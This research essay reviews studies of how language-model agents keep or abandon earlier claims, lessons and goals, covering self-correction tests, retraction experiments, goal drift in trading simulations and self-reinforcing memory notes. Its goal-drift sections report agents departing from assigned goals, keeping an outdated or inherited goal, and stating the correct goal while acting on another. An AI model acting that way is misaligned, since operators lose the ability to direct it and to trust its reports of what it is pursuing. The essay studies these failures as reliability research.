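Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, held a mistaken claim fixed, down to the last character, and changed only its label. The claim might be that 5 × 16 = 96. It appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in some versions the researchers also presented it again as a message from the user, a tool's output or an entry from memory. They then told the model to check its reasoning. The table shows how often it explicitly rejected the claim, in 30 arithmetic problems per model:

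| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Claim repeated as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 90.0% |

Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped Qwen2.5-72B reject it, so the label mattered as well as the repetition. General warnings didn't help much either. When a prompt told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in only 3.3% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to respond to other people's messages but gives them little practice in treating their own thoughts as claims they could reject.

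The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, and relabelling the claim hardly changed their final accuracy, so the failure is fairly harmless in a single arithmetic problem. It's more serious for an agent that keeps notes, because a mistake it works around without mentioning stays in the record for the next session.

These results also suggest that a model would be more likely to point out an error in a summary that arrives as a user's message, as in OpenClaw, than in one presented as its own reply, as in OpenCode. But this protection is fragile. In a related test, Qwen adopted a false memory entry in 3.3% of cases by default and in 70% after a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true. These models could also check every claim by calculation or logic, but an agent can't use either to find out that a supplier has stopped capping requests.

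Other experiments found no clear sign that models are biased against corrections to their own drafts when the corrections are specific and ready to accept. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-tier models write texts that broke a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft and a different model in a new conversation then each decided whether to accept the edit. Across 85 drafts, the original models rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the original models rejected an edit, they almost always cited a supposed flaw in it. The study was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 13 percentage points, and some of the other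 models were much stricter than others.

Some of a model's apparent loyalty to its own earlier statements may come from making the same mistake twice. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models asked to check answers preferred their own to those of other models, and that this preference was stronger on average when their own answers were wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models can retract a wrong answer but seldom do, and that they fail to retract it when they internally believe it is correct. The study tested this by altering the model's internal state as well as by observing it. A model with a false belief will tend to write it down and then approve of it on rereading, regardless of who the note is attributed to. Gemini's critic in the Pokémon run could have failed for this reason.

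### Giving up too much

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what happens when part of the evidence for an answer is withdrawn. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer because B also has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

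In belief revision terms, this is a contraction. If $E_0$ is the original evidence, $R$ the withdrawn part and $f$ the rule for choosing an answer, then the correct answers before and after are

$$y_0 = f(\text{Cn}(E_0)), \qquad y_1 = f(\text{Cn}(E_0 \setminus R)).$$

A conclusion should go only if nothing in the remaining evidence supports it. Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on this task and three others: bAbI, which involves keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which involve logical inference. The table gives their average accuracy:

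| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stand | Answer should change | Should stand, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Every model first answered the priority task correctly, but more than half of the later answers that should have stayed the same were wrong. Letting the models write a brief reason before answering reduced this to about a quarter. In some of the written reasons, the model treated a candidate's loss of priority as a disqualification, so it excluded that candidate and compared only the other two.

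Instructing the models to review the remaining evidence helped little. In tests on five models without written reasoning, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stand. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the priority task and fell slightly on FOLIO. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, helped much more, with average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points on the task used for training. But training on the priority task added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three, so the models may have learned the individual tasks more than a general skill of weighing the remaining evidence.

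The averages also hide large differences between models. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer in 91.1% of the priority cases where it should have, while Qwen3-14B did so in 17.1%.

In the sales report example, suppose the queue also stops the import from running at the same time as a nightly backup, and the operator tells the agent that the supplier's cap is gone. A careful agent would keep the queue for the backup and change only its speed, but an agent that over-retracts would delete the queue and disrupt the backup. An agent whose notes give both reasons for the queue at least has a chance of getting this right.

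An experiment from a few months earlier seems to show the opposite. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave small models short logic problems, edited one premise and asked the question again. When Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had been right at first and the edit changed the correct answer, they kept their old answer 60% of the time. They never changed an answer because of an irrelevant edit. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the edit added supporting evidence, but wrong every time it removed a supporting premise or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

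Both studies tested Qwen3-4B and used ProofWriter, and their results agree more than the headline findings suggest. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the model made every required change on the priority task but kept only 29.2% of the answers that should have stood. On ProofWriter, it found the right new answer in 15.4% of the cases that needed one. Dhanda's small sample scored 0% on ProofWriter problems in which a supporting fact was removed. The same model can therefore give up too many answers on one task and fail to revise them on another. A plausible reason is that the priority task all but identifies the answer in doubt, while a logic problem requires the model to work out which conclusions depended on the missing fact. Most of an agent's goals depend on facts in the less obvious way that conclusions do in a logic problem.

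### Copying a course of action

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a stock-trading simulation to measure how far agents depart from an assigned goal over a long series of actions. The agent manages a fund, and its system prompt might tell it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In the hardest version, it must first pursue profit as a temporary means to that end, then recognise when this phase is over, return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares.

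The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs and drifted only slightly after 64 steps, over 90,000 tokens. Agents also stopped buying the wrong shares more readily than they sold the ones they already had.

Drift could grow because the instructions get further away, or because the agent sees more examples of itself pursuing profit. To separate these explanations, the researchers first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone couldn't explain it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents match the pattern of their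 earlier behaviour.

Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test also counts an agent as drifting if it fails to invest because it answers with more nonsense. This shows that agents can copy the form of their earlier replies, but it doesn't show that they adopt the goal behind them.

Pattern-matching would still explain why a strongly worded prompt greatly reduced drift when the goal stayed the same throughout, but wasn't enough when the goal had to change. An agent that repeats itself looks reliable as long as its first course of action is correct. Google saw similar behavior in the Pokémon run, where Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its context grew very long.

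### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well, Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made it harder and ran it on models from 2025. They measured drift at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, $M_t$ the money in shares that work against it, and $T_t$ the total budget. If an agent has 70% of its budget in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.3. The score depends on what the agent holds now, so it can return to zero if the agent corrects its mistake.

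In the basic test, the agent had to maximise profit for 30 steps while news articles and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards environmental goals. GPT-4o-mini drifted from this goal, but the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave each of the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. In a separate test, called goal reversal, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions without sending a message to announce the change.

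| Model | After taking over from the drifting agent | After the reversal of its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Followed the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it | Followed the new goal |
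| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Didn't recover consistently | Kept to the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually followed the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal |

Menon and colleagues expected agents to drift more when they read their own earlier messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't fit this expectation, because it changed course despite its own record but adopted the drift in a weaker model's record. A record of past behaviour can evidently steer a model that didn't produce it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models failed to detect the new prompt or detected it and still followed their history.

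GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimising emissions as a temporary goal and ten more in the profit phase that followed, before another model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that they should now maximise profit, and they put each new quarter's money into profitable shares. But they kept the environmental shares they had inherited, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps.

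An agent with a false goal could fail in the same way. After learning that the supplier had no cap, the sales report agent might stop building queues for new imports but leave the old one running. If asked for its current goal, it would still give the right answer. This makes a stated goal a poor check, even though Arike and colleagues found that the older models' statements about their goals matched their drift quite well.

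Sunk costs, the money already spent on an investment, may not explain why the agent in the trading simulation kept its old shares. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B on decisions about whether to continue a failing project. Mentioning past spending changed the model's choices by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. The descriptions in those tests stated outright that continuing had poor prospects. In the trading simulation, nothing forced the agent to consider its old shares, so it may never have treated keeping them as a decision.

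Models can also hold correct beliefs and still choose badly in much shorter tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared a model's preferred action with its reports on six facts about its current situation. The preferred action changed 682 times, but the accuracy of at least one report changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from the best action to a worse one, all six reports remained correct.

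It is uncertain how far the trading results generalise. Each test used only ten random variations, and the takeover under pressure started from a single drifting run. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while events pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. There, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after the takeover under pressure. The researchers think the simpler choices made the difference. The agent also had to order the whole queue, which may have helped because it left no separate set of old holdings to overlook.

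GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, was the newest in these tests of goals, and its results suggest that better models can overcome inherited drift, at least in this simulation. Park and colleagues' study is much more recent, but it tests how fairly small open-weight models answer questions, so it can't show how today's strongest agents handle a mistaken goal.

### Why models both cling and let go

Much of the apparent contradiction probably arises because these experiments challenged the models in different ways. In an explicit retraction, the latest message comes from someone else and names the disputed claim. Models react strongly to this, and many give up more than they should. When the counter-evidence is implicit, as with an edited premise or a rewritten system prompt, the model has to notice the conflict with its earlier statement and work out what follows. Inherited behaviour is even harder to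 question, because a list of past trades shows only how the agent has acted and contains no claim for the model to reject.

Models seem to favour their own earlier statements mainly when nothing explicitly contradicts those statements, and some of this apparent favouritism is a repeated mistake or an imitated pattern. The premise that models favour their earlier statements in general is therefore too broad. The narrower premise still supports the argument about false goals, because an agent working alone for days may receive no explicit contradiction.

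In the sales report example, the agent might see the 10 March move to a paid account only as a line on an invoice, with no reference to the queue, so it would probably carry on. The operator's message on 20 March is an explicit retraction, and the agent would probably accept it, perhaps too readily. But its logs would still contain two weeks of slow nightly imports, and it could keep importing slowly out of habit while correctly reporting that there was no cap.

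The operator's message also has the temporary advantage of being recent. In the experiments on advice and retraction, the challenge was the last thing the model read before it answered. After the next compaction, the operator's correction is at best another line in a summary, alongside older notes that still assume the cap.

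## Notes that produce their own supporting evidence

A correction has to compete with everything the agent wrote while it still believed the mistake. The amount of that material depends on whether acting on a note produces records that agree with it, and whether the agent writes new notes from those records. Previous experiments did not settle either question.

This could happen in two ways. A note can keep the agent from making the observation that would refute it, or it can shape the agent's work so that the agent later draws the same lesson from its own record. Both apply to the sales report agent. One fast request would expose its mistake, but the old logs and lessons would remain.

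### Five summaries and no new evidence

On Monday an agent calls an address-lookup service and the call times out. The agent notes that the service is down and switches to a slower method. Its summaries from Monday to Friday all repeat this note, and it never calls the service again.

Suppose that after the timeout, it was equally likely that the service was down or that the call had failed by chance. If the agent counts each of the five summaries as separate evidence that doubles the odds, as in the earlier example of the supplier's cap, the agent's odds that the service is down become $2^5$, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. The copies should not have changed the odds, which should have fallen over time because outages end. If half of the outages still running on one day are over by the next, the probability that the service is still down on Friday is $0.5 \times 0.5^4$, or about 3%.

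The inflated figure also affects whether the agent checks the service. Suppose a failed call wastes one minute and a working service saves 20 minutes. Another try is then worthwhile whenever the odds of an outage are below 20 to 1. At even odds the agent should try again, but once repetition has raised its estimate to 32 to 1, it will skip the call that would correct the estimate.

*Belief Memory* (2026) uses the term self-reinforcing error for a similar trap, in which an agent stores "API X failed" after several timeouts. It proposes storing probabilities instead of flat conclusions. A single copy of its answer made Gemma 3 12B overconfident, so it is uncertain whether more copies would increase the overconfidence.

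### Dropping a tool after bad luck

The problem begins when an agent turns a chance failure into a rule. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how often such a rule changes the agent's next decision. The experiment used 256 invented work settings, such as sending invoices, each with two tools for the same job. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent picked the better tool, which failed because of a temporary error, and a model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

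Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson. Six of the models showed a clear effect, and the other five showed little or none. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of these choices are defensible, because avoiding a tool that has just failed makes some sense if failures come in runs. The effect was about 18 percentage points where the log left open whether failures came in runs, and about 4 points where the log ruled this out. The lesson still contained no observation that the session didn't already have.

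Two other results suggest why avoiding the better tool could make the mistake last. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, and they would do less lasting damage anyway because an agent that keeps using a bad tool soon sees it fail. When the last run with the better tool had succeeded, the lesson written from its failure led the agent to choose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. One recent success seems to be enough to cancel the lesson, but an agent that has switched tools never gets that success. This longer-term consequence is an inference, because in Nakayashiki's sessions the agent read one lesson once and only named a tool.

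The rate fell to 7.5% when the instructions for writing lessons included a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when a single instruction covered both successes and failures and let the model write that nothing needed to change.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) followed agents for much longer. They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The context and the island reset every hour, but the agents' text files remained. The researchers then gave each agent goals, such as building the tallest tower it could in an hour, and compared the results with those of agents new to the island.

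Experience generally helped, but not with the towers. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's. One of the weaker builders had falsely recorded that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from its files, it built significantly taller towers, so the note had been doing harm. The note may have lasted so long because an agent that throws its blocks has few chances to learn about placing them.

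Agents do sometimes retest their own notes. Another agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from a higher spot, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. However, these agents had no deadline, and their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. An agent that must deliver a report by 6 a.m. has less reason to try something its notes rule out.

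### Copying old runs

An agent can repeat a mistake because its record contains an example of it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that stored finished tasks and retrieved similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This is useful when the example is correct, but if it contains an error, the agent tends to copy it. If the agent stores the new output too, later tasks can inherit the error from either run.

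The researchers compared four rules for adding to memory. The table gives each agent's success rate in per cent:

| What the agent adds | Querying health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

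Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, even though they ended with more than ten times as many examples. To check that errors were responsible, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past outputs with correct ones. The gap between this version and the ordinary one widened over time, both when the agent stored everything and when a language model approved what it stored. This is good evidence that errors in a record cause later errors, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the small and now old model used in most of the tests.

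Self-confirming notes may be a bigger problem for an agent that grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store wrong episodes with inflated scores, which retrieval then amplifies.

### Drawing the same lesson twice

When an agent stores lessons as well as raw records of its runs, an error can return after someone has deleted it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". A faulty lesson influences how the agent carries out a task, the agent stores the run, and it later infers the same lesson from that run, even if the original lesson is gone.

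Wang and colleagues split this into three probabilities, which apply each time the agent writes a new lesson from past runs:

- Exposure, $q$, is the probability that at least one of those runs took place with a faulty lesson in the context.
- Generation, $\alpha$, is the probability that the new lesson is faulty, given that exposure.
- Admission, $\eta$, is the probability that the agent stores the new lesson, given that it is faulty and the exposure occurred.

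The probability that all three happen is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta.$$

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten would be a stored, faulty lesson with a faulty ancestor. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it can't show that errors multiply over time. $\alpha$ also doesn't measure what exposure causes, since a confusing task might lead to a faulty lesson anyway. The formula is useful because it separates the points where someone could intervene. Leaving exposed runs out of the input brings $q$ to zero, and rejecting every faulty lesson before storage brings $\eta$ to zero.

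Deleting the original lesson may do neither. Let $S$ be the stored lessons, $D$ the descendants of the faulty one, $M$ the record of runs, and $R$ the set of lessons that someone deletes. Afterwards,

$$S' = S \setminus R, \qquad D' = D \setminus R, \qquad M' = M.$$

If $R$ contains only the original lesson, all of the lesson's descendants remain, and so do the runs it influenced. In the sales report example, the lesson about slow imports may return even if an operator deletes both it and the line about the cap, because the agent can infer the lesson again from the logs when it next consolidates them.

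### Discarding lessons after use

Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design in which the agent stores its raw runs and their outcomes but never stores lessons. For each new task, a selector either shows the agent similar past runs or has the model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, lay out a strategy, or list mistakes to avoid. The selector learns which option has worked on similar tasks, and the agent discards the guidance when it finishes the task.

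The researchers compared this design with three others on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each of three open-weight models went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before a final test on tasks outside the training set.

| Design | What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Persistence | Runs and outcomes | 59.9% |
| Trajectory memory | Runs | 53.5% |
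| Joint memory | Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Abstraction memory | Lessons | 49.0% |

Adding stored lessons lowered average success by 4.2 points, with declines in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations. This may be only because the lessons took up room, since every design had the same limit on how much it could put in the context. It is also hard to attribute Anti-Persistence's lead to discarding alone, because it had a selector and the other designs did not.

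A narrower test dealt with that problem. Both versions wrote guidance for the current task, and differed only in whether the agent stored it afterwards:

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding lessons was better every time, by anywhere from 3.3 to 28 points. This is decent evidence that storing lessons can hurt, but it doesn't show whether the harm came from faulty lessons producing more faulty lessons.

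To investigate that question, Wang and colleagues traced the lessons' ancestry. They flagged a lesson if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent had retrieved it than on tasks where it hadn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. This pattern would appear if lessons passed on their errors, but it would also appear if some types of task were hard. An agent facing a hard type of task might retrieve the same few lessons each time, fail for unrelated reasons, and write more lessons from the failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They don't give group sizes for these figures, and they haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. It is plausible that lessons pass on errors, but these data only show a correlation.

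Their smaller tests gave more mixed results. On 30 tasks that involved operating simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no stored skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong skills therefore lost it about one task, while the useful ones gained it about five. In another test, GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson before it was stored. This raised the lesson-only design's success on the shopping benchmark from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither test has error estimates. Together they suggest that bad lessons aren't always very harmful, and that lessons which look sound to a capable reviewer can still lower performance.

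### Learning badly from correct answers

Notes can also get worse independently of the agent's actions. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that errors accumulate when an agent adds lessons one after another, even if each lesson helps on the task it came from. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by giving the model correct solutions to learn from, so even bad notes couldn't corrupt that record.

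Each puzzle in their main testbed, ARC-AGI Stream, gives the solver pairs of coloured grids. The solver writes a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A generator builds each puzzle by combining one of six ways of selecting objects, such as taking the largest, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring. Because the researchers know each puzzle's type, they can tell when a lesson has mixed several types.

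GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without any memory, then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. It could still solve 18 of the 19 when it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, but only 10 when it updated its lessons after each puzzle, over ten rounds. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but according to the results, that is roughly the share the model still solved.

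The drop from 19 to 10 overstates the damage, because the researchers picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and it doesn't solve the same ones on every attempt. When they repeated the experiment ten times, average accuracy was 70.0% after one-pass consolidation and 55.8% after streamed updates, a gap of 14 points instead of 42.

They also ran ten repeats on a larger set of 33 puzzles:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
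|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row has an unfair advantage because the researchers chose the 33 puzzles by how well the model did on them without memory. The other two rows don't have this problem. Accuracy fell by more than 16 points between the first round and the tenth, even though correct solutions were available throughout. This is strong evidence that repeated consolidation does harm.

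Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of mistake in the notes. First, the model grouped experiences badly before generalising. When it had to consolidate eight new examples at every step, it often merged different puzzle types, though it eventually sorted them correctly when it could wait. Second, it left out the conditions under which lessons applied, so the lessons interfered with neighbouring tasks. Third, when it saw only a narrow range of puzzles, its lessons fitted those puzzles but failed on simple variations. The second mistake turned a cap on trial accounts into a general cap.

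A single bad lesson can trap an agent. In the shopping benchmark, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the item. Removing only that workflow raised the agent's success rate.

### Old notes and new ones

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. After 400 updates, they tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types:

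| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model could see its earlier lessons while it wrote new ones. The score was 20 points lower when it could, although the evidence was the same and entirely correct. This experiment directly supports the idea that existing notes can bias new ones. The figures support the influence of old notes at least as strongly as that of rewriting in place, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step.

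The effect may occur only when updates are frequent. When the model consolidated eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons either made little difference or lowered accuracy. Hiding them also created so many duplicates that the store eventually overflowed the context. The three middle rows have no error estimates, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

The result in the bottom row is more reliable. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 38.6% with no memory and 76.6% with the raw solutions in memory, and it didn't decline as those solutions accumulated. Four hundred rounds of forced rewriting therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the examples. When models could choose what to keep, they mostly kept raw examples and wrote few lessons, and they did about as well when the researchers turned lesson-writing off.

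More capable agents didn't escape the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory inside the coding agent OpenCode, again with 50 test puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked well before the end. Some decline from a best score is normal, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually lucky, and GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting point. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. By the end, memory had helped Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and hurt the other two.

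The length of the context doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Padding the context with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points. The best prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3% in one test. That prompt instructed the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

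Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents should preserve raw episodes and consolidate selectively, but Xiong and colleagues' driving agent showed that raw records can spread errors too. The results probably differ because of how the agents could tell good records from bad. Zhang and colleagues supplied correct solutions, and Wang and colleagues' benchmarks showed the agent whether each run had succeeded. The driving agent did badly when it stored everything and well when it stored only runs that matched the known answer. Raw records seem safest when something other than the agent has marked which ones worked.

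### From faulty lessons to false goals

These experiments measured faulty lessons, poor tool choices and failed tasks. They did not test whether a false goal gains support in the same way, so the claim that it does is an inference.

One reason to accept it is that goals often depend on lessons, as the queue depends on the cap. When the agent renews its belief in the cap, it also renews its reason for the goal. The agent also writes, rereads and consolidates its goals in the same cycle as its lessons.

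The nearest direct evidence comes from Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, analysed logs of GPT-3.5 using Reflexion on simulated household tasks. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed reflection, at least half of the later reflections nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks mentioned the right object. In one task, the simulation showed the agent at the start of every attempt that it had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

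If that description is right, a recorded goal replaced the assigned one and lasted for 14 attempts. When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt, the agent immediately solved two that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its reflections. But it still failed the other 14, so the reflections can't be the only cause of its failures. GPT-4o-mini, a slightly newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. There is also reason to doubt the description, because the paper reports in one place that the original agent took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these tasks and in another that it solved none of them. If it did solve them, it can't have pursued the wrong object the whole time.

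False goals could be harder to dislodge than the lessons in these experiments, where the agent learned from a benchmark whether it had completed the assigned task. An agent working alone may check its work only against the goal it recorded. By that standard, the queue succeeds every night because the import finishes without errors, and the agent stores another good result.

However, the assigned goal usually stays in the context, and a capable model might notice that the recorded goal no longer serves the assigned one. GPT-5.1 did something similar when it recovered from another agent's drift. To test whether an agent's own record can restore a false goal, researchers could plant one in its notes, let it work and consolidate the notes for several days, and then delete the goal to see whether it returns. They could repeat the process with a second agent, using logs from runs that the goal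 had never influenced. If the goal returned only in the first agent, that agent's own record would be the cause.

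## Recording the reasons for a note

If the operator of the sales report agent deletes the line about the supplier's cap, the lesson and the queue that the agent derived from it remain. The operator could easily find them if each entry carried its provenance, a record of its source and what the agent inferred it from. In the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists disagreed about whether a rational believer should keep such records.

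### Foundations and coherence

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, contrasts foundations and coherence theories. Under a foundations theory, an agent tracks the justifications for its beliefs. When something changes, it gives up every belief that no longer has a satisfactory justification and adds any that have gained one. Under a coherence theory, the origin of a belief doesn't matter. The agent tries to keep its beliefs consistent and reasonably well connected while changing as few of them as it can. AGM is a coherence theory because its belief sets don't record the reasons for beliefs.

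The theories differ on what the agent should do on 10 March, when the company leaves its trial account. Under a foundations theory, the agent should stop believing in the cap, because the trial account was part of the reason for believing in it. Under a coherence theory, it may keep the belief, because "we have a paid account" doesn't contradict "the supplier limits requests". An agent whose notes contain no reasons has to follow the coherence theory, even if its designers prefer the foundations theory.

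### Harman's argument

Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in his 1986 book *Change in View*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People rarely keep track of the reasons for their beliefs.
2. Under a foundations theory, people should abandon any belief for which they no longer have an adequate justification.
3. They would then have to abandon most of what they believe, which is absurd.
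4. They shouldn't try to remember more of their reasons, because memory is limited and they need the room for more important things.
5. So people may keep a belief until they have a special reason to give it up, such as learning that their grounds for it were no good.

Harman supported the first premise with the debriefing experiments. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that Harman took them to show that people can't tell when new evidence undermines the basis of an old belief, because they have no record of that basis.

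Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, objected to the third step. He no longer knew how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him recently, which gave him a new justification in place of the lost one. A belief that it would be sunny for next Sunday's family picnic would still be unjustified if he had no forecast and no such track record to support it. Similarly, an agent's note of where a file is may deserve trust without its history if the agent's notes of that kind are usually right. A note of a cap that someone mentioned in a chat is more like the belief about the picnic, because it has no such track record to support it.

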